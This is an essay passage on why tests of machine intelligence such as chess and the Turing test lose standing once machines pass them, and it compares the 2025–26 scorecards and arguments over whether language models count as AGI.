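Chess and the Turing test lost much of their standing as signs of intelligence once machines did well at them. Some people call this moving the goalposts, and others say we found out what the tests really measure. Nobody planned to replace either test, whereas ARC Prize replaces its own tests as machines master them.

### What chess was supposed to show

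In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, said that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the bolder claim that no chess program would ever beat everyone, because a program that could do so would be more than a chess program. It would have general intelligence and moods, and it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Hofstadter offered this as speculation that he might revise. Ernest Davis, who quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembers finding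 it far-fetched even in 1979, but admits that hindsight may have affected his memory.

Experts were unsure for a long time whether a computer would ever defeat the best human chess player. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that in 1978 the chess master David Levy won a ten-year bet that no computer would beat him. In 1984 a panel of experts still couldn't agree on the question. IBM began developing Deep Blue in 1989, after two machines from Carnegie Mellon University had beaten grandmasters.

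### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue chose its moves by search and evaluation. It worked through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It then gave each position where the search stopped a numerical score for how good it was.

Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can reach a position worth +3 to White or one worth −5. After the second, Black can reach +1 or 0. White should assume Black will choose whatever is worst for White, so the first move is worth −5 and the second is worth 0. White therefore plays the second. A chess program can save time by examining the second move first. Once it finds the −5, it can ignore Black's other replies to the first move, because that move is already worse than 0.

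A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, ways to play the next six turns (three by each side). A program that ignores pointless replies can look roughly twice as far ahead for the same amount of work. Deep Blue used special chips to examine up to 200 million positions a second, and it evaluated positions using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by two wins to one, with three draws.

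Hofstadter had thought that a program that could only play chess would never beat the best player in the world, but one did, using methods that would not help anyone talk about poetry.

### How opinions of chess changed

Hofstadter had changed his mind the year before, when Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he now believed a machine could play well without deep thought, as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. In a 2013 profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he was more dismissive: "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He wanted to know how people like Kasparov understand a chessboard, and Deep Blue couldn't help him with that.

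Others disagreed. Monroe Newborn, who wrote an early chess program, argued that programs like Deep Blue were thinking when they played. Stanford University announced a symposium on computer chess in October 1997 whose speakers included Newborn and the psychologist Eliot Hearst, who had written critically about the subject.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", criticised how researchers had approached chess. In 1997 he compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. He thought chess programs captured some human abilities but relied on a player having only a limited number of moves worth considering.

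People often credit McCarthy with a statement of the AI effect: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." The line seems to have spread from an obituary that the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer wrote in 2011, and it is hard to find in anything McCarthy published.

Another famous version, "Artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", misquotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler explains that in about 1970 he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter helped to spread the misquotation as "Tesler's Theorem" in the same book that contains his speculation about chess.

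The misquoted version is about a label for a branch of engineering. People may stop calling route-finding software AI because it has become ordinary, without changing their view of what intelligence is. Tesler's actual statement is about intelligence itself. Taken literally, it means no machine could ever show intelligence, because whatever a machine did would immediately stop counting.

### Turing's imitation game

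Alan Turing's first imitation game also involved chess. In a 1948 report, he imagined a judge playing against two hidden opponents, one an ordinary player and the other a person following written rules as a computer would. Turing had tried something similar and thought the judge might find it quite hard to tell which was which. Copeland (2004) points out in *The Essential Turing* that this was a restricted form of what we now call the Turing test.

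The game appears in a section of the report called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote there that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are little tempted to think it intelligent. So one person might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, did not.

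Desmond and Haslam took a similar view when they compared intelligence to a rainbow. But Turing's remark is about when we *regard* something as intelligent, and even an objective property can be hard to judge. Some philosophers think he also meant that a machine is intelligent if it seems so to an average judge under the right conditions, much as a thing is red if it looks red to normal eyes in daylight. They point out that the imitation game measures how often the judge is wrong, which would be a strange way to test a machine's abilities directly.

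*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from the question "Can machines think?" Turing thought it absurd to answer this by polling people on how they use the words, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden man and woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most people now regard as standard, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

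The new game allowed questions on almost any subject, so it was far harder for a machine than the chess version. Passing was supposed to be good evidence of thinking. But Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail, for example because it couldn't pretend to be human, so failing was not evidence against thinking.

### Language models take the test

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known trial of the standard version. Their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported on two groups of participants, and their 2026 paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a longer experiment.

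The first two experiments had 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to chat with the witness and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes had to decide which was human. Random guessing would be right half the time.

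Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. Both prompts told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. One also told it to play an introverted young person who knew about internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o without the persona and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. After exclusions, they had 1,023 games. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the AI for the human.

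| System | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains this by saying that the models can appear humanlike but may be worse at figuring out what that takes. The prompt seems to have supplied part of the ability, as with the Kpelle schoolchildren's memory for words.

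Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that a model with none would fail by admitting to being an AI. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass, but it doesn't show that the model could have worked out how to pass by itself.

GPT-4.5's 73% is also a strange result for a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human. Interrogators who were right only 27% of the time must have noticed some difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how well a witness fits people's idea of a human, which a machine can do better than a real person.

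### Changing the judges and the pass mark

In their third experiment, Jones and Bergen gave 205 people from Prolific 15 minutes for each game. Interrogators judged GPT-5 with the persona to be the human 59% of the time, compared with 56% for LLaMa-3.1 and 17% for ELIZA. So the earlier results weren't due to a lack of time.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail a Turing test in Finnish, which is rarer in training data than English. They told the model about the experiment and asked it to suggest its own instructions. It came up with the persona of a young Finn who writes short, sometimes unfinished sentences and forgets details. In their final verdicts, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and three were undecided. So at least one newer model can largely work out how to seem human when asked.

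Segersven and Henttonen had only 36 judges, so they can't rule out that people in a larger study would be right about two times in three. They found that the judges did badly because they underestimated how well a model could write informally. In 23 exchanges, a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only two of those decisions were correct. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model could use climbing slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular group, and that the result depends partly on what the judges know about AI.

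Other judges and conditions give different results. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 read pairs of conversations and picked out the one between two humans 78% of the time. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogue were right about 73% of the time. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between AI and humans was narrowing, after 1,916 people and ten AI models judged 37 AI systems at tasks that included conversation, describing images and estimating colours.

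*Who are you?* (2026) points out that fooling 30% of interrogators, which many people think Turing set as the pass mark, comes from a separate prediction. He predicted that by around 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. If this were the pass mark, GPT-4.5 would pass without the persona, because interrogators were right 64% of the time across both groups. But it would fail with the students, who were right 72% of the time. Even ELIZA would come close with the Prolific group, who identified the human in 73% of its games.

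*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that models have passed only very simple versions of the test. That is a fair objection to calling the test finished, but GPT-4.5 with that persona still fooled most of those judges in five minutes.

### Turing's prediction about words

In the same passage of the 1950 paper, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

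This had not happened by 2000, as the disagreement over Deep Blue shows, but it has partly happened since. AI companies sell models with adjustable "thinking" time, and people probably won't object if someone says that a chatbot is still thinking about a question. But anyone who seriously claims that chatbots think, in the sense that people do, should still expect an argument.

Turing predicted a change in both words and opinions, but the first can happen without the second. When he was a student, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations. The word later came to refer to machines, though people did not come to believe that the machines were people. The use of "thinking" could spread to machines in the same way. So even if Turing's prediction came completely true, it would not establish that machines think. Turing himself refused to settle the question with a poll for the same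 reason.

Turing may also have been trying to bring the change about. Copeland quotes memories of the paper from Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and student, who thought Turing intended it more as propaganda than as a deep contribution to philosophy.

Tesler's remark implies the opposite of Turing's prediction. If people stop counting each ability as intelligence once a machine has it, they will keep contradicting anyone who says machines think, however capable the machines become. The reaction to GPT-4.5 fits Tesler's remark better than Turing's prediction. The model's success in the Turing test "barely made the news", according to *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in Scientific American in November 2025.

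### Protecting human pride or learning from mistakes

Tesler thought that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. Hofstadter has made a similar argument, which Scientific American summarises as saying that we downgrade skills to mere mechanical abilities once machines have them, to preserve humanity's distinction.

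The other explanation, which fits chess well, is that people learn that a test was a poor sign of what they cared about. Hofstadter could stop believing that a chess champion must have general intelligence without changing his idea of general intelligence, which included being able to talk about poetry. Deep Blue was a clear counterexample to his earlier belief, and it would have been irrational to ignore it.

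People can go on admiring Kasparov's mind without applying a double standard, because skill at chess can be a good sign of other abilities in a person but a bad one in a machine built only to play chess.

Philosophers raised objections to the Turing test long before any machine passed it, which is good evidence that the objections were more than an excuse. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. It would pass, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. He too may have wanted to protect human distinctiveness, but his objection can't have been a response to GPT-4.5 passing the test.

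Jones and Bergen's results give another reason to doubt the Turing test. GPT-4o knows far more than ELIZA and can solve problems that ELIZA can't represent, yet they did about equally well. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and interrogators who took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human were among the most accurate. Because knowing less helps a witness pass, the test is a poor measure of intelligence, though it may be a good measure of how well a machine can impersonate someone.

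We could tell the two explanations apart by asking people in advance what else a machine that passed a test would have to be able to do. If it passed but couldn't do those other things, they would have good reason to give up the test. If it could do all of them and people still raised the standard without finding any other fault, pride would be a better explanation. Deep Blue is an easy case for the sceptics because it could only play chess. Language models are a harder case because they can discuss subjects as different as chess and poetry.

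An experiment could also show people the same solution to a problem but vary what they are told about the solver. Some would hear that it was a person, some a crow and some a program. Within each group, some would hear that the solver tried every possibility, and others that it saw what mattered and tried only a few. If people are learning which methods take intelligence, their judgments should depend mostly on the method. If they are protecting human distinctiveness, they should rate the crow and the program lower than the person even when the method is the same, and those who care most about being special should do so most.

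Hofstadter's later views are some evidence that he didn't raise the standard for intelligence out of pride. In 2022 he called GPT-3 clueless because it answered nonsensical questions as if they made sense, for instance by giving a record time for walking across the English Channel. In an interview the next year, he said that progress in language models was making some of his deepest beliefs collapse, and that he feared AI would soon far surpass humans. He found this traumatic, which gave him a strong motive to raise the standard again, but he changed his mind about the machines instead.

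## Opposite verdicts on the same generation of AI models

Language models can do so many different things that careful people have examined much the same models and reached opposite conclusions. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57% on a scale where 100% means AGI. Four months later, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argued in the journal Nature that the best language models already had general intelligence. The two groups agree about most of what the models can do and disagree mainly about what to conclude from it.

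### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To score this, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities based on about a century of factor analysis. It puts the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities, adapted the tests psychologists use for them, and made each worth 10 points. They left out six physical or sensory abilities, including touch and smell, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out.

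| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
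| Storing long-term memories | Name someone you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Think of many uses for a pencil, without making up facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a pictured maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

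GPT-5 missed 43 points. It lost 22 of them on the three memory abilities, with 10 on storing memories and 6 each on working memory and retrieving memories. It lost another 7 on speed and 6 on vision. Its scores on storage, retrieval and speed were no better than GPT-4's two years earlier. It could read, write and do simple sums quickly, but it was slow with images and sound. OpenAI has released several more capable models since then, so these totals only describe 2025.

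The zero for storing memories depends partly on the harness. A model that wrote notes to a file and read them the next day could tell you what was on your grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not give it full credit, because they regard similar workarounds as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. Their examples are giving a model a huge amount of text because it can't learn the material, and letting it search the web because it can't reliably recall facts. They argue that the first workaround takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. This is a claim about performance, and better software could make it false.

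The equal weights are a choice too, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that others could be reasonable. If the three memory abilities counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 44%. If we left out speed and memory storage and weighted the other eight equally, it would score about 68%. But some conclusions hold for any choice of weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so its overall score is always at least as high. It got full marks only in mathematics and in reading and writing, so it can reach 100% only if the other eight abilities are given no weight.

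An audit of AGI definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), finds that borrowing the list from psychology helps because people who make claims about AGI can't revise the theory to suit themselves. They can still decide how to adapt the tests, what memory aids to allow and how to combine the scores, so the audit recommends that they disclose those decisions.

### The case that general intelligence has arrived

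Eddy Keming Chen, the philosopher who led the Nature article, is not the Chen who compared definitions of intelligence using Carnap's criteria. He and his co-authors start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then ask what evidence we would accept in a person. We judge whether people understand something by talking to them and seeing what problems they can solve, not by looking inside their heads, and we become more confident as the evidence accumulates.

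Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where Chen and three colleagues worked on the article, describes three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest includes basic literacy and holding a conversation well enough to pass a Turing test. The next requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the best models had reached the first two tiers, and point out that very few people reach the third. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, the models do too.

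Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them calling any exact threshold "inevitably arbitrary" but saying that we can still recognise clear cases, such as humans having general intelligence and pocket calculators lacking it. They treat the concept as vague and argue that language models are no longer near the border.

Much of the article answers objections:

- Models make things up. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and state them confidently.
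- Models have no bodies. They reply that we would consider an alien who spoke to us only by radio intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less so.
- Models don't set their own goals. They compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that answers correctly but only when asked.
- Models have no inner model of the world. They reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different.
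- Models need far more data than a child. They reply that someone who takes ten years to master chess may play as well as someone who takes one.

The chess reply is a good answer if intelligence is what someone can do after learning, however much learning it took. But on Chollet's definition, the player who took one year is more intelligent, other things being equal. Chen and colleagues are using a different concept of intelligence, so they haven't shown that Chollet is wrong.

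Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), had made a similar claim about GPT-4's generation of models. They listed five ways the models were general: the topics they covered, the tasks they could do, the kinds of data they could handle, the languages they knew, and their ability to follow instructions for tasks nobody had trained them on. They considered the last especially important because it extends a model's range from what its designers foresaw to whatever a user can describe. They compared the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of programs.

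Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also wrote that general intelligence needs a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a single yes or no. Hendrycks and colleagues later produced such a scorecard, on which GPT-4 scored 27%. That score doesn't refute their view, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig knew that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. They thought that a machine could be general long before it performed well, and that removing every flaw would take superintelligence.

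### Why the same evidence can mean less in a machine

Several philosophers replied to Chen and colleagues in the comments on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, and that the strength of that evidence depends on what else we know. A glance is usually enough to tell that fruit in a grocery shop is real, but it wouldn't be if you learned that many people had spent years making convincing fakes. Similarly, Maudlin thinks we are entitled to infer more from a good answer when we know an ordinary human brain produced it. He also raised the possibility of a giant table of stored replies, much like the machine Ned Block had imagined.

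Maudlin's point about evidence doesn't depend on the stored replies. As with chess, success at mathematics is a better sign of other abilities in a person than in a machine. A student who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember what she did yesterday, but GPT-5 got 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories. So although it may be fair to require the same abilities of a person and a machine, it is a mistake to accept the same evidence for them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already written in 2023 that when a person passes a law exam, we assume that the person can also do many related things, but that developers may have trained a model narrowly on that type of question.

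Chen and colleagues have a partial answer, because they rely on more than one exam. Success in mathematics, conversation, science and creative work is much better evidence of breadth than success in any one of them. But it is still weak evidence about abilities that none of those tests require, such as remembering things the next day, which isn't needed to write a proof or a sonnet in one sitting.

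Will Conner and Daniel Story thought the replies about bodies and goals were too quick. Conner suggested that a generally intelligent being may need to form new goals when circumstances change. The radio alien and the oracle might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, and Hawking set his own goals and had a body. Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to require some of those abilities. Chen and colleagues could answer that controlling one's limbs isn't a cognitive task. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly exclude motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors".

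Kenny Easwaran doubts that generality can be measured on one scale. Humans are clearly more general than thermostats, but Easwaran thinks some animals, companies and AI systems have ranges of ability so different from ours that neither side is more general. The earlier example was similar, with one agent better at the maze and another at the card game. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, likewise calls human-level intelligence a "tangle" of abilities, so its answer to the question in the Nature article's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

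Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a more hostile reply in Nature, and Marcus posted a longer version as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that Chen and colleagues confuse high scores with flexibility in the real world. In one study they cite, medical models still got questions right after researchers removed information needed to answer them, and became unreliable when the questions changed slightly. In another, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts when people withheld judgment for lack of evidence.

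These findings matter because they concern whether the models have the abilities that their scores suggest. More testing can settle that without anyone agreeing on a definition of AGI. But Marcus and his co-authors also claim that we can learn nothing from similar behaviour about whether the processes behind it support judgment or reliable generalisation. That is too strong, because we find out whether a system generalises reliably by watching what it does in new situations.

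It is also awkward for Marcus to say this, because he co-wrote the scorecard with 32 others. Hendrycks and colleagues try to test underlying abilities and warn against companies training models on the test questions, but they too grade models by whether the models can do the tasks.

Other parts of the reply are weaker. Marcus and his co-authors accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering an original standard of robust, flexible competence. That standard resembles Goertzel's, but Gubrud's earlier definition was about whether a machine could replace people in industry and war. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, though companies can be slow to adopt even very capable technology. Finally, they play down the proofs that language models had found for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems were obscure.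 That argument is harder to make since May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

### How broad, and how good?

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", proposes rating AI systems separately on breadth (narrow or general) and performance. It classes the company's Go program AlphaGo as narrow but better than nearly all players, and ChatGPT as general but only at the lowest level of performance, "Emerging".

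*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes four levels of AGI above "Emerging". A "Competent" AGI performs as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. An "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On this account, no system from around 2024 had passed Emerging.

The words "skilled adult" greatly affect a model's rating. A program that translates Finnish better than 99% of people on Earth may be worse than most translators, because very few people know any Finnish. Someone who compares a model with the general public may therefore rate it two or three levels higher than someone who compares it with professionals, even if they agree on how good every translation is.

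Morris and colleagues define breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target, so breadth also depends on where the target is set. On its scorecard, GPT-5 earns at least 30% of the marks for nine of the ten abilities, at least 60% for five, and full marks for two.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid classes systems only as narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many different tasks a system has mastered. This seems an improvement, since Chen and colleagues and their critics are arguing about cases between the two.

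On this grid, an olympiad medal is evidence of a high level at one kind of task. Calling a model a general expert requires showing that it reaches the expert level on most tasks, including learning new skills. Chen and colleagues have good evidence of expert performance in several fields and of some competence in many more, but this falls short of showing expert performance on most tasks.

### The average and the weakest ability

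An average can hide a serious weakness. A system that scores 90, 10 and 80 on three abilities has the same average, 60, as one that scores 60 on all three. The *geometric mean*, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is about 42 for the first system and 60 for the second.

Improvements also affect the two averages differently. Adding ten points to any ability raises the first system's ordinary average by 3.3. Raising its weakest ability from 10 to 20 increases its geometric mean by about 11, while raising its strongest from 90 to 100 increases it by about 1.5.

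Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires competence in everything essential, so strength in one ability shouldn't make up for having none of another. Instead of choosing one kind of average, Fourati uses a whole family of them:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores on n abilities, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter and gives the uneven system in the example only 24. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5 from 58% (a point higher than in the scorecard's current version) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

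These figures depend heavily on how one treats a score of zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing its zero with a hundredth of full marks instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the summary score from 24% to about 36%. Few tests could distinguish a model with a millionth of an ability from one with a hundredth, so the 24% is much less precise than it looks.

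Fourati also finds it encouraging that 24% is close to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, which was 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and could easily be close by chance.

People are a better test of the idea. A blind professor would get 0 for vision, so a strict geometric mean would also give her 0 for general intelligence, while an ordinary average would only take off some points. Severe amnesia is closer to GPT-5's main weakness. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great trouble forming new memories. He did not think that such a condition stops someone being generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare the models to amnesiacs, but stress how badly the condition limits what a system can do.

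Both descriptions of the patient can be true, because he may reason and talk as well as anyone for ten minutes and still be unable to hold a job. Fourati's measure seems better suited to predicting whether a system can do long, varied work than to deciding whether it is intelligent.

However, the choice of average doesn't affect whether GPT-5 counts as AGI on the scorecard. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%, and all of these averages reach 100% only when every ability does. The type of average changes how far away AGI appears to be, but it would change the verdict only if the pass mark were lower, such as 50%.

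### Where the two verdicts part

Chen et al. and Hendrycks et al. agree on many points. Both think the models are very good at mathematics and writing but make things up. Both leave physical skills out of AGI, distinguish it from superintelligence and refuse to measure it by profit. Both compare the machine with one person rather than with all human knowledge.

The two groups disagree about how many gaps a general intelligence may have. Chen and colleagues require it to do *almost* all human cognitive tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues require every ability on their list. GPT-5 scored zero on one of the ten abilities, and it is debatable whether the other nine amount to almost all. But counting abilities may understate the problem, since many tasks that take people more than a day require them to remember the day before.

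They also use tests for different purposes. Chen and colleagues treat success as evidence of an underlying general ability, so they pay most attention to what the models do best, and a gold medal in mathematics strengthens their case. On the scorecard, a gold medal adds nothing once a model has all 10 points for mathematics, so the total depends on what the model does worst.

The two verdicts also rest on different human standards. Chen and colleagues want a machine to match an individual person, and complain that critics demand more of machines than of people. They could make that complaint about the scorecard, because Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree requires. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on Google DeepMind's levels, says that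 existing tests lack good comparisons with human performance. If we knew how a few hundred graduates scored on the ten abilities, we could replace 100% with a mark that most of them reach. GPT-5 would probably still fail on memory, but the gap between the two verdicts would be smaller.

### Arguing for a criterion

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that no definition of AGI can be neutral. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example. When we call someone healthy, we describe their body and also judge it to be in a good state, so any definition of health includes a view of which states are good. Definitions of AGI likewise include views about which abilities are worth having and which machines are worth building.

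Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such views in definitions that look purely technical. Morris and colleagues say they want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But they leave out physical tasks without explaining why, although a physical task can be just as easy to test as a mental one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also doubt that one set of standards would be best for measuring both risk and progress, since someone worried about extinction and someone worried about unfair hiring software would want to measure different things.

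Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar complaint about Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that language models had the "most important parts" of AGI by 2023. The claim implies that the things those models did badly, such as arithmetic and sticking to facts, were less important, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't say why. They accuse their critics of confusing what AGI should be with what it is. If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right, nobody can separate the two completely, because we have to decide which abilities matter before we can check whether a machine has them.

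The scorecard involves the same kind of decision. A model can earn 10 points for speed but none for judging which goals are worth pursuing, an ability that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think could be part of intelligence. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory supports including speed, but it does so because psychologists have found speed useful to measure in people.

A criterion for AGI can be wrong even though choosing one involves values. Health involves values too, but a definition that counted a broken leg as healthy would be a bad one. We can test criteria for AGI against clear cases in the same way. A rule that denies general intelligence to a blind professor fails, and so does one that grants it to a calculator. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't treat these choices as arbitrary either. They want people to state their values openly and those who will live with the machines to have a say.

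Arguments of this kind rule out bad criteria but leave several reasonable ones, and choosing among those is easier if we know what the verdict is for. A firm that wants a program to manage a building project for a year has good reason to look at the program's weakest abilities, because skill at calculus won't help if it forgets what the client asked for in March. A philosopher who wants to know whether humans are the only beings that can reason about almost anything can overlook a poor memory. Each can justify a criterion that the other should accept as suitable for that purpose. But it is hard to think of a purpose that would justify giving memory storage a weight of 10% rather than 12%.

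Some purposes don't require a verdict on AGI. Seven months before the scorecard appeared, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AGI had "no clear finish line" because abilities would not all arrive together. They noted that a system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it couldn't fold clothes. They advised governments to watch instead for three dangerous capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and AI research without human help.

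## Criteria for AGI fixed in advance, in a contract and in forecasts

In 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract under which Microsoft would have no rights to AGI if OpenAI built it. They couldn't leave the meaning of "AGI" open, because a lot of money depended on it. Forecasters have the same problem on a smaller scale, since they can't score predictions of when AGI will arrive unless they say beforehand what would count.

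### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", but not AGI itself, to help pay for computing power. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

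OpenAI's board would decide when a system met this definition. VentureBeat noted that the board had six members, and quoted OpenAI's explanation that such a system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if its own board decided that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

The definition would have been hard to apply even without this conflict of interest. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks how anyone could measure a system's performance at most valuable work before it was in use, or while legal and ethical worries slowed its adoption. "Most" is also ambiguous. If a program did all office work better than people but couldn't do any manual work, it might or might not meet the definition, depending on whether we counted jobs,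 hours or wages.

### A profit target of $100 billion

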